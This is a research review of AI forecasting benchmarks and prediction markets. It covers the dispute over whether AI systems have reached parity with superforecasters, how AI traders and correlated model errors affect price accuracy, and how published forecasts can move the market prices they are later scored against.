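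Only two forecasters came close to beating the due-date price. Cassi AI's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' median had −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Both intervals exclude zero when not corrected for multiple tests. Dominus considers omitting the correction fair because others had already singled out these two forecasters.

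That argument works better for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since it began. The institute singled out Cassi because it had the highest score among hundreds of entries, and the highest of many scores is likely to be partly due to luck. New questions would give a fairer test of whether Cassi can beat the market.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

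In its July 2026 announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi's system and one anonymous submission had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. In overall accuracy, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). A test like this can fail to find a difference because none exists or because there are too few questions to detect one.

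The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also said the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead. On market questions, Cassi leads by 0.0047 in adjusted score. Dominus's intervals imply that this lead is about 0.4 standard errors if the two scores' errors are independent.

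In its reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that AI systems that keep improving were being compared with a single human sample from July 2024. The institute values market questions because they often require judgement about unusual events, but Good Judgment noted that a sports or climate database could settle some of them, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

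Another objection is that the superforecasters collaborated too little, since research on superforecasting has found that teams do better. Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise with 39 superforecasters who, about halfway through, could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. Good Judgment therefore goes too far in its April article when it says they didn't work in teams, and its later description of people working "largely alone" is closer to the truth. Each question had about eight forecasters on average, while Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16. A larger team with more time to update might have scored better, but nobody knows by how much.

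Good Judgment also argued that the institute had not explored copying, and cited the correlation of 0.994, but that figure is for GPT-4.5, not Cassi. Copying alone probably doesn't explain Cassi's result, because a system that always submitted the latest price would be expected to score about 72.3, and Cassi scored 76.6. Cassi may still start from the price and adjust it. The institute describes a system that searches for current information and combines several models, and an earlier version was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that it adjusted forecasts towards or away from the crowd. If those adjustments improve on the price, they are evidence of forecasting skill, but they don't show how well Cassi would forecast without a market to start from.

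Dominus examined whether the superforecasters simply had an easier mix of questions. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when its price is near 50%, and the human and AI question sets have different mixes of prices. A correction for this difference, based on forecasters that at least roughly matched the market, would change the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction adjusts for how certain the prices were, but it can't show whether prices at the same level were more accurate in 2026 than in 2024.

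### How AI trading could affect the comparison

Cassi's score depends on more recent market prices than the superforecasters' score, which uses prices from July 2024. How AI trading affected the accuracy of these prices is unknown, so the following figures are inferred from the scoring rule and assume that the market's Brier score changes by 0.005.

| Assumed effect of AI trading on the market's Brier score | Cassi's score against prices of 2024 quality | Cassi's lead over the superforecasters |
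|---|---|---|
| Lowered it by 0.005 (better prices) | −0.0270 | 0.0097 |
| No effect | −0.0220 | 0.0047 |
| Raised it by 0.005 (worse prices) | −0.0170 | −0.0003 |

Cassi's published lead is therefore too small if AI traders made prices more accurate, and too large if they made them less accurate. A 0.0047 loss in price accuracy would be enough to account for the entire lead.

These figures assume that Cassi would have made the same forecasts in a market without AI traders. If it uses the price as a starting point, better prices would also have improved its forecasts, and the correction would be smaller. A system that always copies the due-date price would need no correction, because its adjusted score is zero however accurate the price is.

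A change of 0.005 would also require substantial AI influence. In the constructed example of human and AI traders, AI forecasts with half the error of human forecasts would need a weight of about 0.37 in the price to improve the market's Brier score by that much. The improvement would have to be an average across all the platforms that supply Cassi's questions, so if AI traders affected only Polymarket, and Polymarket supplied a third of the questions, its Brier score would have to improve by 0.015.

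Questions with a price near 0 or 100% leave little room for improvement. If the market price is 3% and the true probability is 1%, correcting the price lowers its expected Brier score by only 0.0004. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have such prices, so almost all of the improvement would have to come from the rest. The Brier score on those remaining questions would need to fall by about 0.01 on average, which is equivalent to removing a ten-point error from each price.

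AI trading therefore probably adds less uncertainty to this comparison than chance does. The 95% interval for Cassi's score extends about 0.017 to either side, more than three times the assumed effect. As more questions resolve, the error from chance shrinks, but a change in the accuracy of prices would still shift Cassi's score in the same direction.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects this only to "reset the clock", because the human forecasts will start to go out of date again. But if AI systems answer the same questions in that round, the comparison with people will no longer depend on who set the market prices.

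## Whether AI traders make prices more or less accurate

AI traders can make market prices more or less accurate, which changes how hard those prices are to beat. They can research questions that people neglect, react quickly to news and correct inconsistent prices, but traders that rely on the same few models may all make the same mistakes. No published study appears to have measured the overall effect on a real exchange, so the evidence comes from theory, laboratory markets and data on the accuracy of Polymarket's prices.

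### How AI traders could improve prices

Prices probably have the most room to improve in markets that few people trade. Crane and Strumpf found that low volume in some 2024 election markets weakened traders' incentives and made prices less accurate. A trader who bet on control of the House using the poll-based forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight would have earned 32 cents per dollar at Kalshi's prices and 40 cents at Polymarket's, though both returns depend on a single outcome.

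AI can make markets with small potential profits worth researching. Suppose a trader could earn $20 by correcting a mispriced contract. A person who needed four hours to research the question would make $5 an hour and probably wouldn't bother. A trader using an AI system that could do equally good research for $1 would keep $19.

AI traders' speed may make prices more accurate where public data arrive throughout the day. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) examined a month of contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Unlikely temperatures were slightly overpriced at first, and this error faded as weather information arrived. But the favourites became much more overpriced in the final 1 to 12 hours. A program that checked the weather every few minutes might correct this late overpricing, although the study didn't test whether public weather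 forecasts were more accurate than the prices.

Prices in Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contracts, where bots are already common, seem to have less error to correct. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites a study by Young in which a statistical model using 43 market features, including order flow from Binance, did slightly worse than Polymarket's price.

Arbitrage programs can also make prices more accurate. Suppose the yes contracts on three election candidates cost 50, 35 and 21 cents. Exactly one will pay $1, but together they cost $1.06. A program can buy the no contracts on all three for $1.94 and collect $2 whoever wins. If its trades lower each yes price by 2 cents, the total squared error of the three yes prices falls by 0.0012 whoever wins, a small improvement of 0.0004 per contract.

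AI traders can also make prices less accurate. In Arora and Malpani's test, a small language model traded heavily and lost money. In a live market, a program like that could push prices away from the truth until its money ran out.

### When AI traders share the same errors

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy because some forecasters guess too high and others too low. This works less well when they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose *N* forecasts have errors with the same variance, *σ*², and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average forecast's error is then

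*σ*² × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] / *N*.

For independent forecasts, it would be *σ*² divided by their number. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would give an equally accurate average:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent forecasters. A thousand such agents would count as just under two, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

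A market can give correlated traders too much weight. Suppose ten people each forecast with an error of 0.10, and their errors are independent. The average of their forecasts has a squared error of 0.001. Ten AI traders are individually just as accurate, but their errors correlate at 0.5, so their average has a squared error of 0.0055. Suppose also that the two groups' errors are unrelated and the price is the average of all 20 forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has. If all 20 have the same amount, the price has a squared error of 0.0016, so adding the AI traders has made it less accurate. They improve the price only if they have less than about 31% of the money.

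People's errors aren't independent either, since many people read the same news and polls. If people's errors also correlated at 0.5, adding the AI traders would halve the price's squared error, from 0.0055 to 0.0028. Whether AI traders help therefore depends on how accurate each one is and how similar their errors are to one another and to people's.

### An experiment with copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study markets of language models. In the main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded over three rounds on each of 50 questions. Each agent started with $100, carried its gains and losses from one question to the next, and saw the current price before trading. It bought its chosen answer only if its stated confidence exceeded the price, and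 staked more when the gap was larger.

The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation was still 0.59 when copies of the model answered separately, without a market, so following the price doesn't fully explain why the agents made similar errors.

The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that trading made the answers worse, but it didn't make them noticeably better. The paper is inconsistent about the 67.6% figure. In the text, it is the score for ten honest agents. In one table, it is the score for nine honest agents and one that was told to bet against the truth, and another table lists 68.0% for ten honest agents. Markets with 5 to 40 agents all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, so adding more copies made little difference.

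Using different models made errors less correlated. Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten agents count as about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour certain answers over others. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, but it also raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75.

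These correlations may be higher than those among real AI traders. The agents had to choose between a true and a false answer rather than forecast an event, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Companies that trade on forecasts may also give the same model different research tools and instructions. In the experiment, giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

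### Whether AI traders learn from one another's trades

A price can be more accurate than any trader's own forecast if traders learn from one another's orders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. Three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading a contract on whether a company would reach a profit target. Whether it did depended on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. Each agent knew only some of the signals, but together they knew all three. Trades moved the price according to Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule.

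In the easiest version, the contract paid $1 if at least two of the three signals were yes, and all three were yes. The first agent's yes signal meant there was a 75% chance that at least one of the others was also yes, so it should have moved the price to 75 cents. The second agent could infer from that price that the first signal was yes. Its own signal was also yes, so it should have moved the price to $1.

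The hardest version was based on a well-known logic puzzle. Each agent saw two of the three signals, and the contract paid only if exactly two were yes. All three were yes, so the contract was worth nothing. The first two agents couldn't tell whether their missing signals were yes or no, so both should have set the price at 50 cents. The third agent had to reason that, if its own missing signal were no, the second agent would have worked out the answer from the first agent's price and raised the price to $1.

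Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models. In the two easier versions, the median final price of the correct contract was almost $1. It was about 73 cents in the hard version and 50 cents in the hardest. The averages were much worse, because in some markets the correct contract ended near $0. Galanis had set the opening prices arbitrarily at 30, 50 or 70 cents. Across all the markets, trading barely reduced the mean squared error of the price, from about 0.27 at the open to 0.266 at the end.

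More capable models did better, except in the hardest version. Galanis ran another 576 markets in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many markets ended within 10 cents of the correct value.

| Version | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

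In the hardest version, the main change was that fewer markets ended with prices near the wrong extreme. The share that ended more than 90 cents from the correct value fell from 30.3% across all the January teams to 10.4% in April, while the share that ended close to 50 cents rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A price of 50 cents is a less harmful mistake than one near the wrong extreme, but it doesn't help predict the event.

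People struggle with such problems too. Galanis cites experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 laboratory markets, in which prices reflected less than half of traders' private information. The AI agents' failures therefore don't show that they are worse than people at these problems.

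### Bubbles in markets of AI agents

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a type of laboratory market where human traders often produce bubbles. The models mostly priced the asset near its known value and used less varied strategies than people do.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a similar market and found that the agents behaved more like people. They tested 14 models, in markets with either 20 copies of one model or 24 agents split equally between two models. The agents traded shares that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, while cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it. During bubbles, they described strategies such as chasing momentum. Instructions that discouraged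 these habits made bubbles smaller, while encouraging the habits made bubbles larger.

The two studies' results may differ because they used different models and prompts. Bubbles are less likely in a prediction market, because a contract can't be worth more than $1 and its value becomes certain at resolution. But a trader whose model predicts that recent price moves will continue could push a price too far after news, and traders using the same model might all do so at once.

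### What markets without people can show

None of these experiments mixed AI traders with people. In a mixed market, people could profit by correcting a mistake that the AI traders share. Suppose AI traders have half the money in a market of Kelly bettors and forecast 70%, while people correctly forecast 50%. The price is 60 cents, and the AI traders typically lose 6 to 7% of their money on the first such question. As they keep losing, their forecasts affect the price less, unless their owners add more money. In a market with only copies of the same model, nobody would bet against the shared mistake.

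AI traders might also profit from people's mistakes. Galanis cites an experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which advanced models learned to exploit weaker ones. If AI traders did the same to casual bettors, money would move to the better forecasters and prices would probably become more accurate.

Laboratory agents also receive their information from the experimenter, while real traders must decide which questions to research. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how AI traders respond to one another than of how accurate Polymarket's prices are.

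### The favourite-longshot bias on Polymarket

The favourite-longshot bias is bettors' tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones. If AI traders corrected this mistake, the bias might shrink as automation grew. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* looks for the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 by comparing the price of each purchase with the contract's eventual payout. The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how the study averages the results.

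| What receives equal weight | Return on contracts bought below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% (95% interval −47.0% to 8.3%) |
| Each event, with related markets grouped together | +4.1% |

Automation doesn't necessarily remove the bias, which is clear in politics and in cryptocurrency markets, where bots are probably most active, but absent in sports. Heavy trading doesn't remove it either. Longshot purchases lost 28.7 cents per dollar in the quarter of the sample with the most previous trading, compared with 4.1 cents in the quarter with the least.

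Errors in the middle of the price range matter more for a market baseline than errors at low prices. Contracts bought below 10 cents paid out only 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, which is too little to affect a Brier score much. Those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often than implied, with each market weighted equally. Correcting an error of that size would lower the expected Brier score by about 0.005. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found a similar pattern on both Kalshi and Polymarket: prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%.

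*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* includes results by quarter but doesn't test whether automation affected them. Its results for early 2026 are provisional because they leave out markets that hadn't resolved by the end of March. The choice of dates can reverse a result. When the sample includes only markets that were due to close at least 90 days before the data end, the return on longshots, with each market weighted equally, changes from −6.3% to +30.7%.

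Even a clear fall in the bias over several years wouldn't show that AI traders had caused it. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that the accuracy of prices varies with the subject, the time left until resolution and the size of trades, so the average can change when the mix of markets does. For example, bets on longshots lost 16.3% in politics and gained 2.4% in sports when each market had equal weight. If an exchange went from half politics and half sports to 10% politics and 90% sports, its average longshot return would rise from −7.0% to +0.6% even if people and programs traded as before. New users and lower fees could also affect prices while automation was growing. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar markets, only some of which had gained AI traders.

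### Why a price is unlikely to contain every AI forecast

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to obtain. If they did, anyone could get the information free by looking at the price, and nobody would profit from collecting it. But if nobody collected it, prices would stop reflecting it, and collecting it would become profitable again. Prices should therefore remain just inaccurate enough for the profit from better information to cover its cost. By the same argument, if prices reflected every AI forecast, nobody could make money by producing another one to trade on.

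The constructed example of equally accurate human and AI traders shows how this could limit contamination. If AI forecasts already have a weight of *w*, the extra trader who follows the AI forecast, and buys more contracts the further it is from the price, has an expected profit before costs of

70 × (1 − *w*) × (1 − 2*w*) cents per question.

New AI traders stop entering once this profit only covers the cost of a forecast.

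| Cost of a forecast | AI price weight when entry stops | Squared error of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cents | 0.19 | 0.0078 |
| 10 cents | 0.38 | 0.0067 |
| 1 cent | 0.49 | 0.0065 |

The AI weight stays below 0.5 however cheap the forecasts become, because beyond that point trading on them loses money. The limit is higher if AI forecasts are more accurate than people's. It would be about 0.89 if the AI error were half as large, and would reach 1 only if people's forecasts added no information to the AI's.

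By this argument, complete contamination is unlikely as long as people have information that models lack, but AI forecasts could still have a very large weight in the price. An evaluator would also struggle to tell whether any profit remained. When a forecast costs 10 cents, the price's squared error is only 0.0002 above the lowest that any mix of the two forecasts could achieve.

Some traders use AI forecasts without needing to recover their cost. A developer may run a trading agent as a demonstration, and a casual bettor may ask a chatbot that they already pay for. These traders could push the AI weight beyond the profitable limit for as long as they are willing to lose money.

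Competition also reduces the reward for good forecasts. In Galanis's experiment, an agent's profit rose by about £14 for each extra point on an index of model capability, but fell by about £11 for each extra point in its market's average. People may face the same problem. Galanis cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can discourage traders from gathering information. For example, someone who phones local officials before betting on a ceasefire may give up if bots copy the first trade and take most of the profit. The price would then react faster to public news but reflect less of the information that only people can gather.

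## When published AI forecasts move the price

An AI forecast can move a market price even if its developer never places a bet. If a developer publishes a 70% forecast for a contract that trades at 50 cents, traders who find it convincing will buy and push the price up. Reflexivity here means the effect of a published forecast on the price it is later compared with. This effect can hide a model's skill, because the price comes to reflect the information in the forecast. It can also make a poor model look good, because the price may move towards the forecast even if the forecast is wrong.

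### Changing the price or changing the event

A published forecast can move the price without changing the event's probability. If a model publishes a 70% chance of rain in London on Saturday, traders may pay more for the contract, but rain is no more likely. The forecast's Brier score is the same whether or not anyone reads it, but the model's edge over the market price can change.

Other published forecasts could affect the event itself. If enough depositors believed a forecast that their bank would fail, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Smart and colleagues suggest that voters who see a candidate's price rise might change their votes, but they say the evidence has not settled whether this happens.

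A market's price can most obviously affect the outcome when one person controls that outcome and can watch the price. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. These events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The people could react to the prices, but the study doesn't establish that the prices changed anyone's behaviour.

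Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public prediction can be correct even if people react to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that they treated the outcome *p* as a function of the published prediction *P*, so that *p* = *R*(*P*). A correct public prediction is a fixed point, a value of *P* for which *R*(*P*) = *P*.

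Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they hear a higher price forecast, so that a forecast of *P* dollars leads to a price of 10 − *P*/2 dollars. A forecast of $8 would then be wrong, because it leads to a price of $6, while a forecast of about $6.67 would be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct prediction exists whenever the response to the forecast is continuous and bounded. Palacio-Vera objects that forecasters may never find it, because they would need to know exactly how people will react, including how much people will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

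Herbert Simon applied similar reasoning to election forecasts, also in 1954. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* briefly describes his model, which allows for both voters who favour the underdog and voters who join the side that is ahead. A forecast of 0% can't be higher than the actual vote share, and a forecast of 100% can't be lower. If the vote share changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must therefore equal the vote share that results from it.

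Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict, and a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Their example is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the published forecast, *f*. If the chance is 0.6 + 0.2 × (*f* − 0.5), a forecast of 0.625 is stable, because it makes the chance of heads 0.625. But a forecast of about 0.667 has a slightly better expected Brier score (0.233 against 0.234), even though it is less accurate, because it makes the coin more predictable.

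A stable forecast can also be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people react to them, but that these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an event's probability always equals the published forecast. A forecaster who publishes 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who publishes 0 or 100% is always right. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) calls stability in such settings "a vacuous guarantee of performance".

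Most of this analysis is unnecessary when a forecast moves the price but not the outcome. If the forecast doesn't affect the coin, the chance of heads is always 0.6, and 0.6 is both the stable forecast and the one with the best expected score. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the problem then reduces to ordinary supervised learning. A forecaster judged by Brier score should publish an honest probability and can ignore how traders will react.

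Fixed points matter again when an evaluator scores the forecast against the later price. Suppose the price is 50 cents and always moves 60% of the way to whatever forecast the model publishes. The new price will match the forecast only if the forecast is 50%, so a developer would score best by publishing the current price, whatever the event's true probability.

### One forecast and two prices

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.60 and its contract trades at 50 cents. A model publishes a forecast of 0.70, traders respond, and the price rises to 62 cents. The model and the old price were equally accurate, since each was ten points from the truth. Against the price just before publication, the model's expected edge is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. Against the later price, it is

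0.02² − 0.10² = 0.0004 − 0.01 = −0.0096.

The model now seems less accurate than the market, although the market became more accurate because traders used the model's forecast. The 0.0096 difference is large compared with the edge a good model can realistically have in a busy market.

This can happen even if the traders made no mistake. If they thought the forecast and the old price were equally reliable, with independent errors, they would move the price halfway, to 60 cents. A price of 62 cents means they trusted the forecast slightly more than the old price.

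The effect on the model's edge depends on the true probability, which an evaluator doesn't know. The forecast and both prices are the same in every row of the table.

| True probability | Edge over the 50-cent price | Edge over the 62-cent price | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.0800 | −0.0416 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.0096 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0.0800 | 0.0224 | 60% |

If the true probability is 0.80, the model was much more accurate than the old price, but publishing the forecast removes nearly three-quarters of its edge over the price. If the true probability is 0.40, publishing makes the price less accurate and shrinks the model's deficit by almost half. Comparing models with a price that has reacted to their forecasts can therefore understate the differences between good and bad models.

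A forecast loses less of its edge when the price reacts less. If the price moves a fraction *k* of the way towards a perfectly accurate forecast, the forecast keeps (1 − *k*)² of its original edge, which is 16% when the price moves 60% of the way and 81% when it moves 10% of the way.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the price from just before the forecast was published. If the price is much older, though, the model might know news that traders hadn't yet seen. ForecastBench records two prices ten days apart, so an AI forecast published between those dates could affect only the second.

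### Why a price move doesn't show that a forecast was right

Evaluators who don't want to wait for an outcome can check whether the price later moves towards the forecast. Sports bettors do something similar when they compare the odds they took with the odds just before a match starts. In the example, the forecast was 20 points above the price, and the price then rose by 12 points. An evaluator who rewards this movement would count 60% of the gap as closed and judge the model to be right. But the last column of the table is the same in every row, including the one where the forecast misled the market.

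Checking whether prices later move towards a model's forecasts is a better test of the model if the forecasts can't affect the price. If a developer keeps the forecasts secret and doesn't trade on them, and prices repeatedly move towards them over the following days, the model probably had information before most traders did. Once the developer publishes the forecasts, the same movement might only show that traders believed the model. Even when the forecasts are secret, the price could move because other people asked the same model and traded on its answer.

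Traders who judge their forecasts by price moves have the same problem, because their own orders move the price. Suppose a trader uses the 0.70 forecast on a site with Hanson's market maker, with *b* set to 100 and prices in dollars. The trader buys about 49 yes contracts for $27.44, an average of 56 cents each, which raises the price from 50 to 62 cents. At the new price, the contracts seem to be worth $30.35, a profit of $2.91. But if the trader sold them back, the price would fall back to 50 cents, and the market maker would pay only $27.44.

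The account shows a paper profit of $2.91 whether or not the forecast was good. If the true probability is 0.60, the trader can expect to make $1.93 when the market resolves. If it is 0.50, the trader can expect to lose $2.97.

Copy-trading bots can make the false signal stronger. If they buy after the trader does, the price might rise to 66 cents, which would look like further confirmation of the forecast. The trader could then sell to them at a profit, but the profit would show only that other traders followed the purchase.

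### When the model also reads the price

A model may use the market price in its forecast while traders use the model's forecast in their bets. The price and the forecast then move towards each other even when neither the traders nor the model has any new information.

Let *h* be the people's forecast and *s* the forecast that the model would make if it couldn't see the price. The model gives the price *m* a weight of *λ*, and the model's published forecast *f* has a price weight of *w*:

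*f* = *λm* + (1 − *λ*)*s*

*m* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wf*.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

*m* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wλm* + *w*(1 − *λ*)*s*.

Moving the terms with *m* to one side and dividing by 1 − *wλ* gives the price at which both equations hold:

*m* = [(1 − *w*)*h* + *w*(1 − *λ*)*s*] / (1 − *wλ*).

Suppose the people's forecast is 0.40 and the model's own is 0.70, with *w* = 0.3 and *λ* = 0.5. The price settles at (0.28 + 0.105)/0.85, or about 0.453. The model's forecast settles halfway between the price and 0.70, at about 0.576.

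| | Price | Model's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither responds to the other | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Only the model responds | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.150 |
| Only the price responds | 0.490 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
| Both respond | 0.453 | 0.576 | 0.124 |

The forecast and the price settle quickly. When the model first reads the 40-cent price, it publishes 0.55, which lifts the price to 44.5 cents. The model then publishes 0.5725, and the price rises to about 45.2 cents. Each round removes 85% of the remaining distance, because *wλ* is 0.15. If both weights were 1, no one's own information would affect the price, and any starting price could persist. Real markets may settle less smoothly. Smart and colleagues found that a distorted price can oscillate when traders update their beliefs slowly or follow the price.

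An evaluator who measured how close the model's forecast was to the price would see the squared gap fall from 0.09 to about 0.015. The equations don't contain the true probability, so the gap shrinks by the same amount whether the people or the model was right at the start. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model improved or that its forecast was right.

The feedback also reduces how much the model's own information affects the price. The published forecast has a weight of 0.3 in the price, but that forecast is partly based on the price. If *s* rose by ten points, the settled price would rise by only about 1.8 points.

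Market edge can also be misleading here, because a model can have an edge even when its own information is no better than the people's. Suppose the true probability is 0.55, so the people's forecast and the model's own were equally far from the truth. After the feedback, the model's squared error is 0.0007 and the price's is 0.0094, for an edge of almost 0.009. The model is more accurate than the market because it combines the two sources more evenly than the price does.

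A developer could create a slower version of the same loop by training a model to match market prices. Suppose the model initially forecasts 0.70 and has a weight of 0.3 in the price, while people's forecast stays at 0.40, so the price is 49 cents. After the developer retrains the model to forecast 0.49, the price falls to about 43 cents, and after another round to about 41 cents. The model and the market eventually converge on 0.40, and the model's original information is lost. This cycle is a case of repeated risk minimisation, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as the foundational way to make a performative model stable. The review also warns that such methods may increase bias.

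### Random trades on Manifold

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) provides the best evidence that prices can keep responding to an uninformative signal. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought enough yes contracts to raise the price by five percentage points in one group, bought enough no contracts to lower it by five points in another, and did nothing in the third. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

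The direction of each trade was random, so the trades contained no information about the events. If other traders had fully reversed their effect on prices, the first two groups would soon have had the same average price, after adjusting for differences from before the experiment.

| Time since the trades | Gap between the two groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | About 10 points | 0% |
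| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The gap was statistically significant throughout. At 60 days, it was slightly larger, at 5.9 points, among markets that hadn't yet resolved.

A week after these random trades, prices were still, on average, nearly four points further in the direction of the bet than they would otherwise have been, so the trades would look like skilled forecasts by a measure that rewards price movement.

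Rasooly and Rozzi explain why the price change lasts with a model of cautious traders who have limited money. After an outsider pushes up the price, the other traders buy "No" contracts, but each risks only a limited amount. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the price rose from 50 to 55 cents and then fell back only about 40% of the way. The change lasted longer when traders treated the price as evidence and moved their beliefs towards it, using the same kind of formula as the price-reading model above. When they fully replaced their beliefs with the price, it didn't fall back at all.

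The markets were small, with 27 traders on average. The experiment excluded any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play currency, or about $2. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. Where the number of traders was above the median, 33% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% elsewhere. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the gap closed.

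In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by four points and spent an average of $15.72 per market. The effect again faded but remained visible on each of the six days with complete data. Real money alone therefore doesn't seem to prevent such effects, though these markets were tiny compared with major contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi.

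The effect could be weaker in larger markets, because more traders would notice a wrong price, or stronger, because correcting it would cost more. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a shift of a given size to last longer in very high-value markets, but they haven't tested this. They also cite an earlier racetrack betting experiment in which the effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But the experimenter cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and horse races resolve much sooner than most prediction markets.

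The experiment tested how trades affect prices, and a published forecast might affect them differently. A forecast comes with reasons that traders can check, so its effect could be larger if the reasons are good and smaller if they are poor. Publishing one also doesn't involve buying contracts, so traders who disagree don't have to bet against an existing position. Commenting on a market would be closer to publishing a forecast, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that comments might also shift the price, but they leave the question to future research.

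One comparison suggests that traders pay attention to published probabilities. About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, where anyone could see another forecast. In those markets, 47% of the gap caused by random trades closed within a week, compared with 23% in the others. The outside forecast may have given traders a reason to push the price back. The evidence is weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10% level and questions on Metaculus may differ in other ways. If this explanation is correct, published forecasts can help a price recover from random trades, but a wrong forecast could also keep the price wrong.

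### Published election models

Election models have been a prominent public source of probabilities for years, so they are a useful precedent for published AI forecasts. An event study could estimate a model's effect on a prediction market by comparing the price just before the model's release with the price just after, and estimating how much the price would have moved anyway. No such study of an election model appears to have been published, and the available evidence is mostly journalists' observations.

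On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, prediction markets were "essentially tracking" FiveThirtyEight, according to The Block's *Results* (2018), which compared the site with PredictIt and the blockchain-based exchange Augur. FiveThirtyEight had given the Democrats an 87.5% chance of winning the House that morning, but its live model fell to roughly even odds that night, according to Mediaite's *Nate Silver Calls Timeout on Election Forecast as 538 Model Moves Drastically* (2018). Nate Silver, who ran the site, posted about slowing the model down.

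Traders may have followed the model, but they could also see the votes it was using. If early results looked bad for the Democrats, the price and the model's forecast would both fall even if no trader had heard of FiveThirtyEight. A better test would use a change in the forecast that came from a fault in the model, not from news about the votes. If prices fell within minutes of such a change and recovered after a correction, traders had probably relied on the model. The Block describes its comparison as an experiment with a small sample, and only five people traded in Augur's Senate market.

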